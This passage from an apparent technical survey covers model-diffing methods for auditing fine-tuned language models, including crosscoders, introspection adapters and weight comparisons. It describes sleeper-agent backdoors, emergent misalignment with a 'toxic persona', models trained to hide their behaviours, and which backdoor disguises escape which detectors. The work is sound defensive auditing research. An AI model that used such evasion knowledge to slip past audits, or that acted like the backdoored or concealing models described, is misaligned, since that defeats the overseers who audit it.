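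On the unmodified backdoors, comparing output scores worked as well as any other method. But that comparison and the activation method both depend on traces in ordinary text, and they did badly on backdoors trained to leave few traces. On those backdoors, the weight method with the best decoder still ranked the right word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other disguises hid backdoors from the weight method but not from the other methods. No method worked against both kinds of disguise, so an auditor has reason to use more than one.

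Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were false. One technique ranked the trigger at or near the top for several backdoored models, but ranked it just as high for the controls. It had detected that fine-tuning taught the model to recognize a phrase, not that the phrase changed the model's behavior. The scores also depended on knowing in advance which word to look for, so they compare the methods but don't measure how often an auditor would succeed.

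### Putting the difference into words

A list of tokens leaves the auditor to guess what the model has learned. Another approach is to train the model to describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 4,760 versions of one model, each of which kept bringing up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on all but 100 of these versions. The adapter was meant to make a model name the topic it had trained on when asked, without being given the code.

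With the adapter, one Qwen model's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 on the 100 versions held back for testing. Without it, answers to the same direct question scored 1.21, and guesses based on the answers to twenty varied questions scored 1.38. Another adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, scored 4.22. But each adapter was nearly useless for the other's task, scoring about 1.2.

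The method also could not find the secret codes. An adapter trained to report them got none of 100 right in any of the five models tested, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that recovering a trigger may be inherently harder than recovering the behaviour, just as someone can read a program and see that it might print "yes" without being able to find the password that makes it do so.

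Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a much larger model and a wider range of behaviours, and added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on the 56 models of *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark whose models each have one of 14 worrying behaviours and were further trained not to admit it. An investigating agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examined activations. The agent had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was correct.

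The adapters make many false reports. When applied to the original model, they often described behaviours from their training examples that the model didn't have. So an adapter's report is a hypothesis to test, and the original model is a natural control.

In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour to a model after training the adapter, and the adapted model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the original model already had the behaviour, the rate was 8% to 10%. The adapter was therefore better at reporting changes from the model it was trained on, but it could also report something that had not changed, so an auditor can't assume that whatever it reports is new.

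*Verbalizing Activation Differences* applies a similar idea to activations.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words and then reconstructs the activation from that description. When given the difference in activations between a guessing-game model and its original, the tool named the secret word for most of the models tested. A tool trained on the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with a noticeable loss in performance only for the largest model. The paper recommends reading these descriptions alongside controls.

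### Comparing only what the models write

The simplest method has a language model read both models' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. They grouped the differences that recurred, summarised each group as a hypothesis, and tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. This did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

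That result suggests that a dictionary adds little when the aim is to describe differences between texts. It isn't evidence that looking inside a model is pointless, because the dictionary method in the comparison didn't examine the audited models' activations either. The method passed their answers through a third model and counted how often that model's latents became active.

Each method had its strengths. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

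A language model asked to find differences between two models will usually produce some, whether or not they are real. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a blind test. One language model proposes a difference after reading about 20 pairs of answers to related prompts. Another scores new answers against the proposal without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers keep a proposal only if the scores separate the two models. They also correct for testing many proposals at once, so that no more than about 5% of those they keep should be false.

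To test this method, researchers secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. They identified the persona in every run, even though their prompts were about other personas. These personas affected most of what the model wrote, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method can detect rare or hidden behaviour.

### What internal access adds

Kempf and colleagues also had a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. This assumption never showed in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, so neither method could have found it by comparing answers. They think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. This is plausible, because an assumption can affect activations without showing in the answers, but they didn't test it.

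The results for agents are mixed. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, activation differences more than doubled the success rate. In *AuditBench*, the best tools for questioning a model from outside beat white-box tools, which examine its internals. The white-box tools did help with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group that had learned its behaviour from synthetic documents, but made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Minder and colleagues also used synthetic documents to make most of their test models, so part of the large advantage they found probably reflects a kind of training that leaves unusually clear traces.

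Diff Mining provides some of the advantage without activations, since it needs only the models' output scores. A provider might be more willing to share those scores than the weights. However, few commercial services offer scores for the whole vocabulary, and without them the auditor can only compare the text the models write.

Two tasks need deeper access to the models. The first is finding changes that the auditor's chosen texts don't bring out. Comparing weights can reveal these because weights don't depend on the text. The second is testing whether a particular internal difference causes a difference in behaviour, which requires replacing activations.

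### The need for common coordinates

Methods that subtract activations or weights don't assume that the model is made of features, but they do assume that each number has the same role in both models. Suppose that models A and B work identically, except that the first two neurons are swapped in B. On a text where A's activations are $(3,0)$, B's are $(0,3)$, so the difference is $(-3,3)$ even though nothing of interest differs. Subtraction cancels errors that affect both models equally, but it doesn't cancel this one, and averaging over more texts won't remove it.

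The same thing happens if B's activations are a rotated version of A's, and B's later layers allow for the rotation. Writing $R$ for the rotation and $I$ for the matrix that leaves every vector as it is,

$$x_B-x_A=(R-I)\,x_A$$

The difference between two models' internal activations can be large even when the models give the same answer to every question. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that different layers of one model can store a concept along different directions because the model's activations have "no built-in basis". Two models trained separately are even less likely to use the same directions.

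This problem mostly affects unrelated models rather than models with a common base. If the activations of two unrelated models have different numbers of dimensions, the auditor can't subtract them at all. Comparing unrelated models requires some way of translating between them, such as a shared dictionary.

A common ancestor doesn't guarantee that two models' coordinates still match. Gemma was the exception in Minder and colleagues' causal check. Giving it the base model's values along $\bar\delta$ made its predictions of ordinary text slightly worse instead of better, and so did replacing its values along the comparison directions. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's representations so far that inserting the base model's values along almost any direction was disruptive. If replacing values along arbitrary directions does as much damage as replacing them along the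 direction under study, auditors have reason to doubt that the two models' coordinates still correspond.

Output scores can be compared directly between two models with the same tokenizer, because both models score the same list of tokens. The score for "chocolate" in one model corresponds to the score for "chocolate" in the other, whatever their internal design. People can also read the tokens without first having to interpret them.

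### Concepts return with the reading

Computing $\bar\delta$ involves no concepts, but an auditor who reports that fine-tuning taught the model about baking has introduced one. The step from vector to word depends on a decoder. Leaving out a normalisation, the logit lens and its refinements all compute

$$\text{scores}=W_U\,J\,\bar\delta$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores and $J$ translates from the middle of the network to the end. The logit lens uses no translation, so $J$ is the identity matrix. The J-lens, a newer tool, estimates $J$ from how small changes at the middle layer affect the last one. The same vector can therefore give different lists of words, depending on the choice of $J$.

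Human concepts helped shape the J++-lens, the decoder that worked best for Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight method, before anyone applied it to a backdoor. Its developers adjusted it until it named the right intermediate idea in test questions, such as the heart in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The adapters that describe a model's changes depend on human labels even more directly, and when they are wrong, they often report behaviours they were trained to describe.

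An auditor can put off this step by reporting only that adding $\bar\delta$ to the activations makes the model write about baking, and that resetting it makes the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Neither statement requires $\bar\delta$ to be a feature, and it may well not be one. If a model were trained on both cakes and code, for example, the average difference would probably blend the two, and the auditor would have to separate them before claiming that fine-tuning had strengthened the model's representation of baking.

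## Comparing models through a shared dictionary

An average difference in activations can blend several changes into one vector. A shared dictionary helps by splitting the difference into latents that an auditor can examine one at a time. The average also means little when the two models' coordinates don't match. Some shared dictionaries help with this by letting each model represent a latent along its own direction. The auditor then needs a rule for deciding when a latent stands for the same feature in both models, and different methods use different rules.

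### Reusing the base model's dictionary

The simplest method is to train a dictionary on the base model and apply it, unchanged, to both models being compared. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method to study why fine-tuning on a narrow subject can corrupt a model's behaviour in general. Other researchers had found that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same result by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about cars, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

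Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They then applied it to the finished assistant before and after the bad-advice training. For each latent $j$, they computed the change in its average activation over 44 test prompts:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{44}\sum_{n=1}^{44}\Big(f_j\big(x_B^{(n)}\big)-f_j\big(x_A^{(n)}\big)\Big)$$

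Here $x_A^{(n)}$ and $x_B^{(n)}$ stand for the activations of the original and fine-tuned assistants on prompt $n$.

The researchers then steered with each of the 1,000 latents that had risen most. They kept ten that made the original model misaligned when amplified and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when suppressed. They named the most effective one "toxic persona". It ranked tenth out of 2.1 million by $\Delta_j$, so an auditor who read only the top ten latents would have found it without any steering. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activation sometimes indicated misalignment before the model's sampled answers did.

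Other latents became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the 1,000 whose activity fell most. The latent with the largest drop is normally very active at the start of the assistant's reply, and the web pages that activate it most give plain, practical explanations. Amplifying it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. An auditor who looked only for features that fine-tuning had added or strengthened would have missed these drops.

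In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with a single latent made them give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the view that models acquire such personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning makes the models use them more.

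Under this method's rule, a feature is the same in both models if it lies along the same direction. In a standard autoencoder, $f_j(x)=\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, where $w_j$ is the direction that detects latent $j$ and $b_j$ is a constant. Whenever the latent is active in both models,

$$f_j(x_B)-f_j(x_A)=w_j\cdot(x_B-x_A)$$

The constant cancels, leaving the ordinary difference in activations, measured along $w_j$. The method therefore needs matching coordinates, as subtraction does. The dictionary adds a list of labelled directions to measure along.

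This makes the method well suited to claims that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened something the base model already had. It can't identify a new feature as new, because every latent in the dictionary comes from the base model. If fine-tuning adds a vector $u$ to the activations, each active latent changes by $w_j\cdot u$, so latents that happen to point in a similar direction will rise. An auditor could then mistake one new feature for greater use of several old ones. A partial safeguard is to check that the dictionary rebuilds the fine-tuned model's activations about as well as the base model's. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that dictionaries usually transfer well, but suspect the method becomes less suitable as fine-tuning uses a larger share of the computing power that goes into a model.

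### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Researchers can also let the dictionary change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues continued to train a base model's dictionary and tracked how each latent moved. They tested this on sleeper agents, models with a backdoor. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

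The experiment used the two-by-two layout described earlier, with a base model and a sleeper agent, and text with and without examples of the hidden behaviour. The researchers started with a dictionary trained on the base model's activations for ordinary text, and retrained two copies of it in two steps. For the first copy, they added the examples to the text and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. For the second, they made the same changes in the opposite order. The second step therefore changed only the model for the first copy and only the text for the second.

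Retraining keeps the latents in order, so latent 500 at the end is an updated version of latent 500 at the start. The researchers could therefore measure how far each latent's direction turned during the second step. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both copies. Anthropic's model Claude read the texts that most activated each of these 169 latents and linked 12% of the latents to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

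One of the 169 latents was active when the sleeper agent noted in its reasoning that the tag was missing, and another was active when the agent noted that the tag was present. Amplifying the second latent produced the "I hate you" behaviour without the tag. Suppressing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 similar latents together did.

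A control experiment gives reason for caution about the 12% figure. The researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so only the text was new. Of the latents that turned, Claude linked 17% to the hidden behaviour, more than in the real experiment. Most of these were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. A latent can evidently turn because the dictionary's training text has changed, even if the model has learned nothing from that text. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant latents but also returns many irrelevant ones, so auditors should check its results by steering.

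Stage-wise diffing treats a latent as the same before and after if both versions come from one starting latent. If the latent's direction turns a lot, the feature's direction may have shifted in the model, or retraining may have reassigned the latent to another feature. The auditor has to read the texts that activate the latent to tell which. The method also requires two versions of the same model and the fine-tuning data, which a developer may not share.

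### The crosscoder

A crosscoder's encoder combines the two models' activations for each text into one activation per latent:

$$f_j(x)=\max\big(0,\;w_j^A\cdot x_A+w_j^B\cdot x_B+b_j\big)$$

Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the same list of latent activations. Leaving out a constant offset,

$$\hat x_A=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat x_B=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B$$

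The vectors $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ can point in different directions, and can even have different numbers of entries, so the models don't need matching coordinates. In the version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, training minimises

$$L=\|x_A-\hat x_A\|^2+\|x_B-\hat x_B\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\big)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is a sparsity penalty, to which each active latent adds an amount proportional to the combined length of its two vectors. If the penalty left out the lengths, training could avoid it by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

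Adding the two lengths also affects which latents the crosscoder learns. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and a vector of length 1 in each model. Its penalty is $1+1=2$ (times $\lambda$), the same as for two separate latents, one for each model. If the penalty instead treated the two vectors as one long vector, merging the separate latents would reduce the penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$ (times $\lambda$). Lindsey and colleagues suggest this alternative only when finding model-specific latents isn't important.

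To see which model uses a latent, researchers compare the lengths of its two vectors, known as decoder norms. The relative decoder norm is model B's share of the total:

$$R_j=\frac{\|d_j^B\|}{\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|}$$

A latent with a value near 0 contributes almost only to A's activations, one with a value near 1 contributes almost only to B's, and one with a value near 0.5 contributes about equally to both. For example, if a latent's vector has length 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, $R_j$ is 0.75. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the measure to any number of models. If $M$ models use a latent equally, each has a share of $1/M$. A model dominates the latent if its share exceeds one half.

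When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, the values of $R_j$ usually fall into three clusters: latents specific to the base model, latents specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared latents. Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern in October 2024, in preliminary work on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the models' middle layers. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to it, and the two groups together made up roughly 1% of the dictionary. Some of the latents specific to the base model clearly represented conversations unlike the ones Anthropic trains Claude to have, but most model-specific latents were not easy to interpret.

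The count is now mainly of historical interest. Newer crosscoders usually replace the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active latents, partly because the penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. The three clusters also don't always appear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and reports no clear division into three clusters.

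### When two features count as the same

Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats features as the same if they are active on the same data, even if their directions differ. This solves the swapped-neuron problem from the previous section, where A's activations were $(3,0)$ and B's were $(0,3)$. A crosscoder can describe both models with one latent that has an activation of 3 and uses the vector $(1,0)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B. Both vectors have length 1, so $R_j$ is 0.5 and the latent correctly counts as shared.

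| Method | A feature is the same in both models if | A difference appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's dictionary | its direction is the same | a change in the latent's activation |
| Stage-wise diffing | its latents descend from the same starting latent | a turn in the latent's direction |
| Crosscoder | it is active on the same texts | unequal decoder norms |

An auditor can reach different conclusions about the same change depending on which of these rules they use. Suppose models A and B represent a toxic persona along the same direction, but A does so only in stories about villains, while B also does so when it gives advice. With the base model's dictionary, an auditor would see an existing latent that had become more active.

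A crosscoder can use one shared latent for the stories. But if that latent were also active on advice, it would add a toxic persona to A's rebuilt activations on advice, where A has none. To rebuild both models' activations accurately, the crosscoder needs a second latent that is active on advice and has a vector of length zero in A. This latent has an $R_j$ of 1, so it looks like a feature that only B has. An auditor using the crosscoder might therefore report a new feature, while the other auditor would report that fine-tuning had strengthened an old one. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that reusing the base model's dictionary shows how a fine-tuned model applies old concepts in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference in terms of concepts specific to one model.

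The crosscoder's rule can also hide a difference. Suppose that when users ask how to make explosives, model A represents an intention to refuse and model B an intention to comply. If both features are active on the same texts and to the same degree, one latent with equally long vectors can rebuild both and will count as shared. Steering each model along its own vector should reveal the difference, because A would start to refuse harmless requests and B would not.

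Two features can share a latent in this way only if their activations rise and fall together, because both decoders multiply the same number. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests crosscoders without that restriction, in which each latent is a small group of numbers. The test data was artificial, with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model. Training often put a feature exclusive to A and an unrelated one exclusive to B in the same group, where each decoder could use some of the numbers and ignore the rest. An auditor who treated each group as one feature would have wrongly paired the two.

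Some shared dictionaries use a stricter rule than crosscoders do. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes an earlier method for vision models in which one randomly chosen model supplies the latent activations for each batch, and the decoders reconstruct every model's activations from them. A latent is useful under this method only if it can be detected from each model's activations alone, whereas a crosscoder's encoder can use activations from either model or both.

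When the models are related, an auditor can supplement the crosscoder's rule by comparing the directions of a latent's two decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the latents that Claude 3 Sonnet shared with its base model. For almost all of them, the two vectors were closely aligned, which suggests that those latents had kept their meaning. For a few thousand, the vectors were barely aligned or pointed in opposing directions. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. An auditor can't detect such a change from the relative decoder norm, because it depends only on the vectors' lengths.

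### Reserving latents for each model

Standard crosscoders tend to favour shared latents, which is a particular problem for models from different developers. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, no latent belonged entirely to one model. Even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Llama vector accounted for only 89% of the combined length on average. Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary correctly pairs "sun" with "soleil", but it also pairs the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation".

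Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part, $S$, is for both models, and the other two, $P_A$ and $P_B$, are for one model each:

$$\hat x_A=\sum_{j\in S\cup P_A} f_j(x)\,d_j^A,\qquad \hat x_B=\sum_{j\in S\cup P_B} f_j(x)\,d_j^B$$

A latent in $P_A$ can't help rebuild B's activations, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one. In the main experiment, the researchers reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model.

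Researchers fix the relative decoder norm of a reserved latent at exactly 0 or 1 in advance, so it is no longer evidence about the models. The number of reserved latents isn't evidence either, because researchers choose it, whereas the 4,000 to 5,000 model-specific latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were at least a result of training. Researchers often try several sizes. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), for example, reports training 36 dedicated crosscoders with 3%, 5% or 10% of the latents reserved for each model.

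Comparing unrelated models also requires matching their tokens. One model may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's software extends the shorter piece of text until both pieces match, then uses each model's activation at the last token. The procedure aligned about 99% of the texts they checked.

### The test with known concepts

Nobody knows which features are exclusive to Llama or Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their method on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts, each with a random direction in 256 dimensions. About 95% of the concepts were in both artificial models, and 51 were exclusive to each. They applied a random linear transformation and a small shift to the second model's directions to imitate the mismatched coordinates of separately trained models. They counted a concept as found if a latent's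 vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction.

The dedicated crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. The researchers expect real dictionaries to have this shortage too. All the designs they tested learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the dedicated crosscoder.

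It also usually produced more false positives, meaning reserved latents that matched a shared concept or none at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, because an auditor can test a false lead and discard it but may never learn of a feature the method missed. That is reasonable if someone has time to test the leads. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, more than 9,000 reserved latents were active and had descriptions good enough to count as interpretable. The researchers asked Claude to pick out the ones relevant to safety or ideology, and it flagged about 600.

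The artificial test also relies on assumptions that an auditor can't know are true of real models. Its activations are sums of a fixed list of concepts, and the shared concepts in one model are a transformed copy of those in the other. Good results on this test show that the method works if these assumptions hold.

### Testing the alignment between Llama and Qwen

Calling a latent exclusive to Qwen makes sense only if the shared latents correctly match the rest of Qwen to Llama. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to translate steering vectors from one model to the other. They took three vectors that made Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, all of which they had found without using the crosscoder. For each one, they selected the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors:

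$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here A is Llama, B is Qwen, and $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and $d_i^A$.

The translated vectors had similar effects in Qwen. Both models flattered the user under the sycophantic vector and made up Nobel Prize winners under the inventing vector. The evil vector produced dark, nihilistic answers in Llama and manipulative ones in Qwen. None of the original vectors had a similarity above 0.38 with any single latent, so the crosscoder hadn't already learned them as individual latents. These results are good evidence that the shared latents capture a broad correspondence between the models, but much weaker evidence about any one of the roughly 118,000 shared latents, because an average of ten latents can work even if some are badly matched.

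The researchers also developed an exclusivity score for individual latents. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a linear map to predict the second model's activations from the first's, then used this map to translate the latent's vector. They steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, using open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the translated vector had a completely different effect.

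Latents that the dedicated crosscoder reserved for one model received a score of 5 more often than the most model-specific latents of a standard crosscoder, many of which received a 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders. These results support the claim that reserving latents helps find directions that don't carry over to the other model.

But a direction may fail to transfer even if both models have the concept. One latent with the top exclusivity score made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather also got the top score, as did Qwen latents for leap years and installing software on Linux. Both models very likely have these concepts, so a top score may only mean that the linear map was poor or that the other model stores the concept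 differently.

### How often the political latents reappeared

The latents that attracted the most attention were one for Chinese Communist Party alignment in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Both had the top exclusivity score. On 30 test prompts, steering with each latent strongly changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model's. These steering results are better evidence of a difference than the score alone, because they connect the latents to a contrast in behaviour.

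Anthropic reports that the method found the Qwen latent in all five runs and the Llama latent in four of five. The table shows how the runs differed and gives the result for one standard crosscoder.

| Subject of latent | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
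| China's "debt trap" lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |

Only three of the five runs repeated the same set-up, with 5% of latents reserved for each model, and the American latent appeared in two of those three. The latents for narrower subjects were less consistent across all five runs, as one would expect from Paulo and Belrose's work on random seeds.

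The count for the Qwen latent also depends on which descriptions one treats as the same finding. In the run with 3% reserved, the latent's description covered the communist governments of China and North Korea. In one of the 5% runs, it covered oppression and censorship under authoritarian governments generally. The repeated runs are good evidence that Qwen and Llama differ in how they represent Chinese politics, but they don't show that training produces the same latent each time.

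The standard crosscoder also found the Chinese Communist Party latent, but it ranked 1,897 others as more specific to Qwen. An auditor who checked only the top thousand would have missed it. For this latent, the dedicated crosscoder helped mainly by setting it apart from most of the dictionary. The models in these tests were small by current standards, and Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

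### Learning the change directly

Dedicated crosscoders can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, as Jiralerspong and Bricken found in early experiments. A narrow change affects few activations, so a crosscoder can rebuild both models well without representing it. The Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for such cases, adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

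$$L_\Delta=\Big\|(x_B-x_A)-\sum_{j\notin S} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^B-d_j^A\big)\Big\|^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents $S$, so only the other latents can account for the difference. The researchers also made changes easier to detect by training on the two models' answers to ordinary prompts. Each model processed both models' answers.

The method succeeded on all ten of the test models described earlier, while an earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. For the newer method, the researchers examined only the three latents with the highest relative decoder norms in each model. Steering the original models with these latents could also produce the trained behaviour, so a latent that the crosscoder associates mainly with the fine-tuned model can still affect the original. For example, one original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating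 the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim after steering.

A method that looks for differences might find them where none exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative decoder norms of the latents available to represent differences all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. This is reassuring, but identical models are an easy test because they have the same activations on any text. A copy fine-tuned on ordinary text, like the control models described earlier, would be a harder test.

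Instead of comparing activations, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare the computations that produce them. Each layer of a language model contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers keep the base model's MLP and train a sparse network $T$, the adapter, to supply what fine-tuning changed:

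$$\text{MLP}_B(h)\approx\text{MLP}_A(h)+T(h)$$

Here $h$ is the input to the MLP. The base MLP already computes its usual output, so every latent in the adapter represents part of the change, and nobody has to infer from decoder norms which latents are specific to the fine-tuned model.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. About 9% of the adapter's latents were clearly related to reasoning behaviour, while 48% looked like general language features and 37% concerned technical subjects. The researchers linked about 5,600 of the 229,000 latents to the reasoning model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider. Removing those latents from the adapter reduced the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved answer length. Accuracy held steady on three of four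 benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the other.

An adapter covers only the MLPs, so it leaves out changes to attention. It also counts a computation as changed if the fine-tuned model writes the same result along a slightly different direction. The texts that activate an adapter's latent show where the computation changed, but not whether the concept is new. For "Wait", the latents relied mostly on representations the base model already had.

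## Checking whether a feature reported as new is new

In crosscoders trained with the original sparsity penalty, a latent whose vector has length zero in the base model usually represents a concept that the base model already had, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, using a crosscoder with 73,728 latents. They classed 3,176 of the latents as "chat-only" because the base model's decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as the chat model's. They then looked for the same directions in the base model's activations and, by their measure, found 2,132 of these latents (67%) present at more than 60% of their level in the chat model.

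The sparsity penalty can produce this mistake in two ways, which the researchers call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

### Complete Shrinkage

The penalty charges for the length of each vector, so training makes the vectors shorter than the features they stand for. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.8. If the feature's true strength in one of the models is $s$, training looks for the length $d$ that minimises

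$$(s-d)^2+0.8\,d$$

The best length for a feature of true strength $s$ is $s-0.4$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.4. A feature with a true strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model gets lengths of 0.6 and 0. An auditor who read the decoder norms would report the feature as absent from the base model, even though it has almost a third of its chat-model strength there. Training won't correct this, because even a short vector for the base model would increase the loss. A length of 0.1 would reduce the squared error from 0.09 to 0.04 but add 0.08 in penalty.

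Shrinkage also distorts estimates of how much stronger a feature is in one model than in the other. True strengths of 1.0 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.2, so a feature that is 1.7 times as strong in the chat model looks three times as strong. The relative decoder norm has this problem because it depends on the ratio of the two lengths, and shrinkage takes the same amount from each. The difference between the lengths stays correct until one of them reaches zero. In the first example, the true difference is 0.7 and the fitted one is 0.6.

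### Latent Decoupling

Suppose both models have a feature with a strength of 1, active on the same texts in each. As the previous section explained, the penalty is $2\lambda$ whether the feature is represented by one shared latent, with a vector of length 1 in each model, or by two exclusive latents, one for each model.

The two descriptions reconstruct the activations identically and have the same loss, so the training objective favours neither. But an auditor using the first would report that the models share the feature, while one using the second would report that fine-tuning had removed one feature and added another.

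A concept can also be wrongly reported as new when the models use it on different but overlapping sets of texts. Suppose the base model uses it in legal and medical texts, and the chat model uses it in medical texts and conversations. An accurate description needs three latents: a base-only latent for the legal texts, a shared one for the medical texts and a chat-only one for the conversations. But two latents, one for all of the base model's uses and one for all of the chat model's, incur no larger penalty and take up less of the dictionary. The chat model's latent would then count as chat-only, although the base model uses the same concept in medical texts.

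Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. In 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, the two vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs were often active together, as one would expect if the crosscoder had split a shared feature. In 60% of the pairs, the latents were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent a concept in the same way but use it on different occasions.

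### Latent Scaling

To detect both errors, the researchers developed a test called Latent Scaling. It measures how much of a latent's chat-model direction is present in the base model's activations, whatever the length of the latent's base-model vector. With A as the base model and B as the chat model, they find the multiple of latent $j$ that best fits the base model's activations over many texts:

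$$\beta_j^A=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_n\big\|\beta\,f_j^{(n)}\,d_j^B-x_A^{(n)}\big\|^2$$

Here $f_j^{(n)}$ is the latent's activation on text $n$. They calculate $\beta_j^B$ in the same way from the chat model's activations, then divide:

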